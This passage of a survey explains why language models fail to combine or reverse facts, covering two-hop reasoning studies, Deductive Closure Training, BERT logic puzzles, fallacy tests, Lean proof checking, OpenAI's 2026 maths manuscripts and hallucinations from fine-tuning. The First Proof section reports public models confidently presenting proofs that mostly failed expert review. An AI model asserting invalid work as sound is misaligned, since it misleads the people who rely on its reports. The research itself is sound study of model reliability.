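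Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found support for this idea in a small model trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model learned each fact individually, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step training questions. It could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in such questions during training, even if the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained the model.

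The researchers found that the lower layers had correctly identified the middle person, Hay in the example above. The upper layers had mostly learned to turn an answer the model had already found into a word, because recalling single facts requires nothing more of them. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reaches a compatible result by measuring how much models of different sizes can store. It finds that models seem to have to learn each fact twice to answer two-step questions immediately, but not if they use a chain of thought.

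Zhang, Wang and colleagues then had their model process each question twice through the same layers, feeding the result of the first pass into the second. This largely solved the problem. But Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that such controlled studies train the model to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Two of the three versions of their own looped model answered new two-step questions almost perfectly after training on answers alone. When they trained the model on every token, its accuracy rose and then fell, although it still recalled both facts.

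Larger models have become better at combining facts, without any change of design that we know of. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt wrote questions that combine real but unrelated facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age when he died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

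| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-step questions. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended by counting from 1 to 300. These numbers contain no information about the question, but they give the model more tokens to process before it answers. Adding them raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%. Greenblatt could not completely switch off Gemini's reasoning, so there is a small chance that it sometimes used a hidden chain of thought.

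The models were better at looking up two facts independently than at using one to find the other. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 always correctly added the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death. But Opus failed when it also had to go from a sum to an element. Asked which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, it was wrong in all 128 attempts, while Gemini was right 80% of the time.

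### How a missed conclusion becomes a false one

If a model can't work out who composed *Abyssal Melodies* and answers "I don't know", it fails to state a truth that its training text implies, but it says nothing false. It produces a falsehood when it guesses, which models often do because most tests reward guessing. In the experiment with invented people, each group had 30 names, so a model that picked one at random would be wrong 29 times out of 30, even though every sentence it had learned about them was true in the invented world.

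GPT-4's 33% score for celebrities' children counts "I don't know" as a failure, although the prompt instructed the model to give that reply when it couldn't name the child. Some of the other 67% may therefore have been "I don't know" replies rather than false answers.

Unlike the missing birthdays, the composer's name is in the corpus, and a reader could give it by reversing a sentence. Better training or prompting can therefore help. For questions with several steps, the simplest method is to have the model write out a chain of thought.

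Each step in combining facts is a chance to go wrong. Suppose a model recalls each fact correctly with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. Without lucky guesses, it will answer at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of two-step questions correctly, and at most 0.9⁵, or 59%, of five-step questions. To get 90% of five-step questions right, it would have to recall each fact about 98% of the time.

The remaining 41% of five-step questions go unanswered if the model says "I don't know" whenever its memory fails, but nearly all of them get false answers if it fills each gap with a guess. Later steps can be valid and still not help. For example, a model that misremembers Tesla's age as 85 and then correctly identifies the element with that atomic number will give the wrong answer, "astatine".

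Recall failures are unlikely to be independent, because a model that can recall one fact about a famous person can probably recall the others too. Errors therefore cluster in fewer questions, leaving more questions with none. If the model recalls each fact 90% of the time, the share of five-step questions for which it recalls every fact could range from 50%, if no two failures fall on the same question, to 90%, if the failures always coincide. The calculation also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, but a model that checks its steps may correct some.

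*Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives evidence that errors spread this way even when a question needs only one fact. It reports that reasoning first lets models recall facts that they otherwise almost never produce. Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation, as with counting to 300, and the rest comes from writing down related facts, which lead the model to the answer. But when the model hallucinated some of those facts, its final answer was also more likely to be a hallucination.

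### Training a model on what its statements imply

With chain of thought, a model derives the conclusion each time someone asks. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, tried to have the model derive conclusions beforehand and then train it on them. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Ordinary training raises the probability of the statements in the corpus, and Deductive Closure Training is meant to do the same for their consequences.

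The method starts from a statement, the seed, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model then:

1. writes other statements that the seed implies or contradicts;
2. estimates the probability that each statement, including the seed, is true.

A program then considers every way of labeling the statements true or false and discards the inconsistent ones. If the seed is true, everything it implies must be true and everything it contradicts must be false. The program chooses the most probable remaining labeling, multiplying the probabilities of the individual labels to calculate the probability of each labeling. It then fine-tunes the model on the statements labeled true.

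For example, suppose a model gives the seed statement "Whales are fish" a probability of 0.55. The model then generates "Whales have gills" as an implication of the seed and "Whales are mammals" as a contradiction of it, and gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. If the seed is true, whales must have gills and can't be mammals, and the product is 0.55 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.006. If the seed is false, the most probable labeling is that whales have no gills and are mammals, with a product of 0.45 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.36. The program therefore labels the seed false, even though the model gave it a probability slightly above one half.

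Akyürek and colleagues prove that a model can become more accurate by learning from its own text, for a simplified version of the method and under two conditions. Suppose the model's answers to the seed questions are right at least 80% of the time, and seeing a right one raises its chance of answering a related question correctly from 40% to at least 50%. Even if wrong seed answers never lead to a right answer, the model will answer the related question correctly at least 80% × 50% = 40% of the time, which is no worse than before. Any right answers that do follow from wrong seed answers add to that 40%.

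Akyürek and colleagues tested Deductive Closure Training on Llama-2-7B. On reversals of parents and children, the model answered 2.2% of questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3% after Deductive Closure Training, while accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. The gains were smaller for names and descriptions. Accuracy on those reversals rose from 3.7% to 10.7% when the name came first in training, and from 3.0% to 15.7% when the description did. The researchers used a general instruction to write implications, and think that one designed for reversals would do much better.

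The method also raised the model's accuracy in judging whether claims about people and things were true from 71.7% to 83.5%, without any outside information. In a second test, which used pairs of similar claims of which only one was true, the share of pairs where the model called both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. The implications may account for little of this improvement, since training only on the seeds that the model rated as probable gave 80.0% on the first test and 20.4% on the second.

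A third test required the model to combine new facts with old ones. A model that learns Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as prime minister should also change its answer about the prime minister's wife. With ten such changes, the model correctly answered 0.7% of the questions about their consequences after ordinary fine-tuning and 30.0% after Deductive Closure Training. With 1,000 changes, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%.

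Akyürek and colleagues generated only the direct implications of each seed, so most of the consequences were still missing. Writing them all down isn't feasible. Reversing every sentence at most doubles a corpus, but the number of combined statements multiplies with each added step. If every person and thing has 20 recorded relations to others, there are 400 two-step statements about each one and 8,000 three-step statements.

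Statements can also be consistent with each other and still be false. If the model in the example had given "Whales have gills" a probability of 0.9 and "Whales are mammals" a probability of 0.1, the program would have labeled both the seed and the statement about gills true, with a product of about 0.45 against 0.36. The model would then have trained itself to be more confident in both falsehoods. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that the method may perpetuate hallucinations in some subjects. Taking the seeds from an error-free corpus would ensure that the seeds were true, but the model could still infer false statements from them.

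## Inference rules learned from correct examples

A model can learn an invalid rule from true examples if none of them contradicts it, as with the earlier rule that odd numbers are prime. An experiment with logic puzzles showed that adding plenty of correctly labeled negative examples isn't enough to ensure that a model learns the right rule.

### Logic puzzles about Alice

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, on puzzles like this one:

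Alice is kind. Alice is tidy.
If Alice is kind, she is happy.
If Alice is happy and tidy, she is calm.
Is Alice calm?

The correct answer is "true" if the conclusion follows from the facts and the if-then statements, and "false" otherwise. A method called forward chaining always finds the answer. It starts with a list of the facts, adds the conclusion of every if-then statement whose conditions are all on the list, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here the first round adds "happy" and the second adds "calm", so the answer is "true" and the puzzle takes two steps. The puzzles used between 5 and 30 adjectives and took at most six steps.

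BERT can do forward chaining. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step, and this version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. They then tested whether ordinary training would produce a model that worked equally well.

The training puzzles came from two sampling methods. In Rule-Priority sampling, a program picks facts and if-then statements at random and then computes which adjectives apply to Alice. In Label-Priority sampling, it first picks at random which adjectives apply, then picks facts and if-then statements that fit. Both methods can produce every possible puzzle, and both label every puzzle correctly. They differ only in how often each kind of puzzle comes up.

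The researchers generated 560,000 puzzles with each method and set some aside for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | No steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
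| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Forward chaining works equally well on both kinds of puzzle, so a model that had learned it would not have scored so much lower on one kind than on the other. Guessing at random would give the right answer 50% of the time.

Training on a mixture of both kinds didn't solve the problem. BERT again scored at least 95.6% on new puzzles from the mixture. But when the researchers slightly changed Label-Priority sampling so that there were more ways to prove a conclusion, accuracy on six-step puzzles fell to 55.2%.

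### Counting instead of deducing

BERT used the number of if-then statements in a puzzle as one clue to the answer. Adding an if-then statement can never make a provable conclusion unprovable, and it may make another conclusion provable, so "true" is more often the right answer when there are many of them. In the Rule-Priority puzzles, "true" was the right answer for 49.9% of those with 38 if-then statements and 92.7% of those with 80. A model could do well on puzzles with many if-then statements by counting them, without deducing anything.

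To test whether BERT relied on this clue, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced set of puzzles, in which the number of if-then statements, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. BERT trained on the original puzzles scored 95.5% on original six-step puzzles but only 88.3% on balanced ones. BERT trained on the balanced puzzles did better on both, and it scored 68.1% on six-step Label-Priority puzzles, compared with 57.3% for BERT trained on the original puzzles. That is far below the 99.0% of the model trained on Label-Priority puzzles, so BERT had probably learned other clues too.

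Removing all such clues is impractical, because they become stronger in combination. "True" was right for 90.8% of the puzzles with 15 facts. It was right for 97.5% of those whose statements also had a certain average length, and for 99.1% of those that, in addition, had exactly 58 if-then statements. To balance this last group, the researchers would have to discard all but 1.8% of it, leaving equal numbers of "true" and "false" puzzles. To keep the group the same size, they would have to generate about 56 times as many puzzles, and this would remove the clue for only one combination of numbers.

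Better data collection would not have prevented this. More premises generally prove more conclusions, so the clue will appear in almost any collection of correctly labeled puzzles. BERT is much smaller than current models and had to answer without a chain of thought, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But the reason it failed applies to any model that learns from examples.

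### Equal loss, different rules

The clues BERT relied on led it to a few wrong answers even on puzzles like those it was trained on, so further training might in principle have corrected it. In other cases, two models can have the same loss and still behave differently, even with unlimited data, so the loss provides no basis for choosing between them. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) call this problem non-identifiability in *Position*.

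One of their examples is a language in which every string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. All of these strings obey two rules:

- The numbers of a's and b's are equal.
- No a comes after a b.

Suppose someone gives the model the prompt "abaa", which already breaks the second rule. The model can still follow the first rule by adding two b's, or it can break both. No string in the language starts with "abaa", so the model's completion doesn't affect its loss on the training corpus or on new strings from the same source.

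Reizinger and colleagues trained a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, on strings from this language. They then gave it eight-letter prompts that broke the second rule. The trained model produced equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time, whereas the untrained model never did. They also trained two other models with extra data that encouraged one to keep the numbers equal and discouraged the other from doing so. All three models reached the same minimal loss on test strings but differed widely in how often they obeyed the first rule.

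Since the loss didn't favour the first rule, the 43.7% must come from inductive bias, the tendency of a model's design and training procedure to favour some rules over others. Inductive bias often leads to sensible generalisations, but it doesn't guarantee that the favoured rule is valid.

If a web-scale corpus contains at least a few examples of almost everything, the loss will usually differ between a valid rule and an invalid one. But the difference can be very small when the cases that distinguish the two rules are rare, as in the experiments on knowledge overshadowing. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result, in a simplified setting, for the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. They show that a model can lack this ability when the prompt is long enough, even if its loss is arbitrarily close to that of a model that has it.

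A low loss or a high score on familiar problems is weak evidence that a model has learned a valid rule, because a plausible but invalid rule can give the same answers on those problems. A better test uses problems where the two rules give different answers.

### Fallacies that people share

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. They used the Erotetic Theory of Reasoning, a psychological theory that predicts when people will reason badly. According to the theory, people treat a premise with several alternatives as a question and new information as an answer to it. This is efficient, but it can make them discard an alternative too early.

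A program based on the theory generated 383 problems for which it predicted a fallacy. The researchers put them into imaginary settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory, so that models were unlikely to have seen them before. One problem had these premises, slightly reworded here:

Either cosmic dust transmutes and vital mercury bends time, or cosmic dust grants immortality and vital mercury affects spirits.
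Cosmic dust grants immortality.

The model then had to state what followed, if anything. The premises imply that vital mercury either bends time or affects spirits. It is tempting to conclude that vital mercury affects spirits, because the second premise matches the second alternative, but this doesn't follow. Cosmic dust might both transmute and grant immortality, while vital mercury bends time and doesn't affect spirits. The first alternative would then be true, so both premises would be true and the tempting conclusion false. People make this kind of mistake too. In a similar problem about playing cards, 60% accepted the invalid conclusion.

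Richardson and colleagues tested 38 models, the newest from early 2025, and analysed each answer in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini translated the answer into logical notation without seeing the premises.
2. A logic program checked whether the premises could be true and the answer false. If they couldn't, the answer was correct.
3. The program based on the theory calculated whether people would be expected to accept the answer.

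The researchers counted an incorrect answer as a human-like fallacy if people would be expected to accept it. They then calculated the share of each model's incorrect answers that were human-like fallacies.

The study measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Among models with higher ratings, a larger share of errors were human-like, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.0265). A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. But higher-rated models didn't give more correct answers. On average, 40.6% of a model's answers were correct, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7% across models.

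Changing the order of the premises often changed the answer. Order does not affect validity, so a model that applied a valid rule would give an equally valid answer in either order. When the researchers reversed the premises, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered half of the problems on which it had committed a predicted fallacy, and GPT-4.5 correctly answered 68% of the problems on which it had done so. Some answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway, but the effect was statistically significant for most models.

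These scores are little evidence of how often models reason badly in general, because the researchers kept only problems for which the theory predicted a fallacy. The measure of correctness is also lenient, since an answer that merely repeats a premise counts as correct. Differences in how much the models tried to conclude may therefore partly explain why ratings did not correlate with correctness.

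Richardson and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have learned from more human text that contains fallacious reasoning, in which case they would be imitating mistakes. True text could also teach the same fallacy. Suppose an exam is either on Monday in Leeds or on Friday in Hull, and a student learns that it is on Friday. It must then be in Hull, because the same exam can't be on both days. People often state alternatives that exclude each other without saying that they do, and in these cases the invalid step always leads to a true conclusion. A model that learned from such examples could apply the same step to cosmic dust, where the alternatives don't exclude each other.

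### Negation

Some mistakes in logic produce statements that can't be true whatever the facts are. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, call these strong hallucinations. In one of their examples, Llama-2-7B was given the sentences "A young girl rides her bike" and "This little girl is riding her bike" and had to decide whether the second follows from the first. Its instructions were to answer "entailment" if the second couldn't be false when the first was true. It correctly stated that the second couldn't be false, but then gave the answer for sentences that don't follow.

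Asher and Bhar argue that such errors are inevitable because of how models assign probabilities. A language model divides a total probability of 1 among all the strings it could write. It might give "It is raining" a probability of 0.02 and "It is not raining" 0.03, leaving 0.95 for everything else. But exactly one of these two sentences is true, so a rational person's degrees of belief in them must add up to 1. A rational person would also give a probability of 1 to logical truths such as "It is not both raining and not raining" and "It is not both snowing and not snowing", but a model can't give 1 to both strings.

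The proof treats the probability that a model writes a sentence as the model's degree of belief in it, which is doubtful. A model may give "It is raining" a low probability simply because it could write many other things. Suppose it gives "It is raining" a probability of 0.02 and "It is not raining" a probability of 0.03. If it has to choose between the two, these become 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1 as they should. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, which require this kind of choice.

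Asher and Bhar also argue that a model will eventually make a logical error if its chain of reasoning is long enough. If each step has a probability of 0.99, a chain of 100 steps has a probability of only about 37%, and they conclude that at some point an unrelated sentence will become more probable than the next valid step. This doesn't follow, because each valid step can remain by far the most probable continuation, in which case a model that always chose the most probable continuation would make no errors. The argument is stronger for a model that sometimes chooses less probable continuations, because the chance of at least one error can grow with every step, as it does when a model combines several facts.

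Asher and Bhar propose treating "not" as an operation instead of as another token. Their program takes the model's probability for the sentence without "not" and subtracts it from 1. If the model gives "A penguin can fly" a probability of 0.1, "A penguin cannot fly" gets 0.9. The program can also handle "if A, then B" by reading it as "not both A and not B". Asher and Bhar report accuracy gains of 13% and 91% on two sets of problems about whether one sentence follows from another. They needed to fine-tune the model only on sentences without negation.

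Like Deductive Closure Training, the operation makes a model's probabilities more consistent but can't ensure that they are accurate.

### Proofs checked by a computer

A proof assistant doesn't rely on a model having learned valid rules. It is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, whoever or whatever wrote them. The earlier argument about Madonna looks like this in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, if the file has already introduced the terms "Human", "Mortal" and "madonna":

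```
theorem mortality
  (h1 : ∀ x, Human x → Mortal x)
  (h2 : Human madonna) :
  Mortal madonna := h1 madonna h2
```

The labels h1 and h2 stand for the premises that every human is mortal and that Madonna is human. The conclusion, "Mortal madonna", comes next, and the proof follows the symbol ":=". The proof applies h1 to Madonna and uses h2 to satisfy the condition that she is human. Lean checks that this produces the stated conclusion. If someone swapped "Human madonna" and "Mortal madonna", the argument would be that Madonna is human because she is mortal, and Lean would reject it.

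A long proof consists of many such steps. Each must follow from the stated premises, from Lean's axioms or from theorems that Lean has already checked. The author may temporarily fill a gap with the word "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning, so readers need to check that the finished proof doesn't depend on a "sorry" and that the author hasn't added any axioms.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems, each with a Lean proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms and that anyone can recheck them with a separate program. The model could have found a proof by deduction, by a lucky guess or by a crude clue such as the number of if-then statements, but Lean would accept the proof only if every step was valid.

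### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and come from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, from late November 2026. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

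Errors emerged within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others to repair a proof, clarify an assumption or correct a citation. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae reports that experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

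Outside mathematicians have so far checked only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his work in number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, in some of the proofs. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

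OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts on the first day, or 2.4% of the collection. This isn't an error rate, because some revisions didn't concern errors of reasoning and experts had barely begun to read the other manuscripts. The withdrawals show how an error can spread to results that build on it.

### When the formal statement means something else

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but it can't check that this statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0 so that division always gives an answer. This makes it easy to prove in Lean that 1/x = 0 for some number x, by choosing x = 0. In ordinary mathematics, no such number exists. The proof is valid, but a reader who gave the formal statement its ordinary meaning would believe something false.

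A formal statement can also have a condition that nothing satisfies. "Every prime number divisible by 4 is less than 10" is true, because no prime number is divisible by 4. If the author of a Lean file accidentally includes an impossible condition in a theorem, Lean will accept a proof that establishes nothing of interest. The author must also notice when a manuscript uses one name for two things, as with the two John Smiths.

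Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the informal one, which is much less work than checking the whole proof. For OpenAI's ten August results, noze points out that a reader needs to compare only twelve formal statements with the text, instead of working through 249 pages. The reader must also check the definitions behind each statement, because they can contain mistakes too. The review status in the files was "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not yet begun.

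Comparing the manuscript with the Lean file is especially important when the same model helps write both. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that people prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that had found the results, and that the model then formalised them. If the model misunderstood a definition, it could make the same mistake in both the manuscript and the Lean file.

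A short, well-known statement is easier to compare with its formal version. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. plby has published a Lean proof of this result, *Erdos90*, outside OpenAI's repositories. Many mathematicians know what the conjecture claims, so they can judge whether the formal version matches it. Hardly anyone may be able to do this for a technical result on a question that few people have studied.

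### What the 2026 results show about the models

Current models reason far better than BERT did, and they improved quickly during 2026. In February, eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, made up of ten research problems with unpublished solutions. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, publicly available systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI believed an internal model had probably solved at least five, and later six, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six.

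By September, OpenAI was claiming to have solved a much harder problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that an internal model produced a proof about whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. The question carries a $1 million prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification.

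These results are evidence that a model that learned from examples can sustain a long valid argument. They are also hard to reconcile with Asher and Bhar's prediction, unless errors become certain only in chains longer than research proofs. But passing Lean shows only that the final argument is valid. The model may have produced many invalid arguments first, and it may not have been able to tell them from the valid one without Lean.

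The results without Lean proofs are better evidence of how reliable the models' reasoning is, because nothing outside the model checked every step. Estimating an error rate would also require knowing what happened with the problems that didn't lead to a published result. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. If the model usually reported that it had failed on these problems, its reasoning is more trustworthy than if it usually wrote a convincing but invalid proof, as the public systems did in February.

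Mathematics also suits proof assistants unusually well, because its premises can be traced back to a few axioms. For claims about medicine or history, a proof assistant can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but someone still has to find out whether the premises are true.

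## Fine-tuning on new facts that are true

Fine-tuning a model on true statements can make it give more false answers about other things. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on true facts that it didn't know. The model eventually learned them, but it then gave wrong answers to many other questions it had been able to answer before.

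### Sorting facts by what the model knows

The model was PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions made from entries in the Wikidata database, such as "Where is Paris located?", with the answer "France".

Gekhman and colleagues first tested which questions the model could already answer. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four other questions with their answers. For each prompt, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most probable token and 16 generated by sometimes choosing less probable ones. They then sorted each question into one of four categories based on its 170 answers.

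| Category | Answers from the most probable tokens | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right, but some of the other answers were | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
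| Unknown | Never right, and neither were the other answers | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with their true answers. All the sets were the same size, but the share of unknown facts varied from none to all. They removed any fine-tuning question about a person or thing that also appeared in the test, so the fine-tuning text neither answered the test questions nor contradicted their correct answers.

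### Accuracy on other questions

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the fine-tuning set. By then it had learned most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all. The table gives the percentage of correct test answers for fine-tuning sets that contained only one category of fact.

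| Facts in the fine-tuning set | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known questions, at the peak | Highly known questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The overall scores are low partly because the model didn't know the answers to a third of the test questions to begin with. The damage is clearer on the highly known questions, which the model answered correctly with every prompt before fine-tuning. After 50 passes through unknown facts, it got 44% of these questions wrong.

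One possible explanation is overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. But long training alone did little harm, since 50 passes through highly known facts left accuracy almost unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues also removed the unknown facts from the mixed sets. This made almost no difference at the peak, when the model had learned few of them, but after 50 passes the models trained without them did better. The harm therefore came with learning the unknown facts. A simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

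accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all facts in the set) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all facts in the set)

If half the set is unknown, learning that half lowers the predicted accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. The actual accuracy of a model fine-tuned on such a set fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8%.

Unlike the false answer about the dentist John Smith, which combined two sentences in the corpus, these false answers were about subjects that the new sentences didn't mention. However, PaLM 2-S had learned its older facts from ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model's entire corpus is free of errors.

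### Learning to guess or losing old facts

Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to give answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support. If a model has no information about where Benedict is, training it to answer "Hubbard County" also trains it to answer without using stored information. It may then do the same with other questions, even when it could have recalled the right answer.

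In the same study, fine-tuning on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on questions about seven relations that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Learning unknown facts about where places are, for example, could increase errors about who founded a company. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on these questions, compared with up to 14 points for the relations in the fine-tuning sets. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that when models faced unfamiliar questions, their false answers tended to resemble the answers in unfamiliar training examples.

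Another explanation is interference. A model stores many facts in the same weights, so changing those weights to store a new fact may damage old ones. Such damage could also affect other relations, so the evidence from those seven relations doesn't show which explanation is right. Gekhman and colleagues did not try to distinguish facts the model had forgotten from facts it still stored but failed to output.

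### Training on fictional biographies

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch, which let them control the entire corpus. They invented people with unique names and gave each a birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of residence. A program wrote biographies by putting these facts into varied sentences, such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". The researchers tested the models on new wordings, so a model couldn't succeed just by memorising sentences. Learning took place in three phases:

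1. The model learned how common each birthplace, employer and so on was, regardless of the person.
2. Its performance stopped improving. It predicted facts about people no better than a model that knew only these general frequencies. The more people there were, the longer this phase lasted.
3. It learned facts about individuals.

During the second phase, the model developed its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. To predict a birthplace, the model had to draw on the person's name. When the researchers gave an untrained model the attention patterns of a trained one, the second phase disappeared.

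The model started making confident false statements about people missing from the corpus as soon as the third phase began. For an unseen person, a model can do no better than give each value a probability equal to its overall frequency. With 100 equally common employers, its average loss would be log 100, or about 4.61. A model that gave one employer a probability of 0.9 and divided the rest evenly among the other 99 would have an average loss of about 6.83, because it would usually favour the wrong employer. Zucchet and colleagues used this kind of excess loss to detect overconfidence.

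The earlier town example assumed that the model guessed evenly among dates for residents it hadn't seen. A model that strongly favours one date would be wrong about as often, but its guesses would be harder to distinguish from facts it knows. Zucchet's models, however, were less confident about unseen people than about those in the corpus, so their probabilities still partly indicated which answers were guesses.

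The researchers then fine-tuned a model on biographies of new people. Within the first few hundred training steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. When the researchers instead fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in its original corpus, there was no collapse, and accuracy for those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

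These results favour interference. The models had already completed every biography with a fact before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could hardly have taught them a new habit of answering. Their attention patterns also stayed stable while performance collapsed. A very small network with no attention, trained to match random keys with values, showed the same rapid forgetting. Zucchet and colleagues therefore attribute the damage mainly to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store many of the associations between names and facts.

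The biographies are closer to an error-free corpus than PaLM's training text is, because every sentence in both stages was true of the fictional people.

### New names that resemble old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They fine-tuned each model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When that model was fine-tuned without the unknown facts, its accuracy ended at 95.8%.

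To find the cause, the researchers taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names that combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the cause were a general habit of guessing or a lack of space for new facts, both kinds of name should do similar damage. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity measures how close the model's internal representations of the invented places were to those of real cities before fine-tuning.

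| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Combined name with two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Combined name with one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Combined name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, the combined names lowered accuracy by 39 points, while the random codes never lowered it by more than 4.

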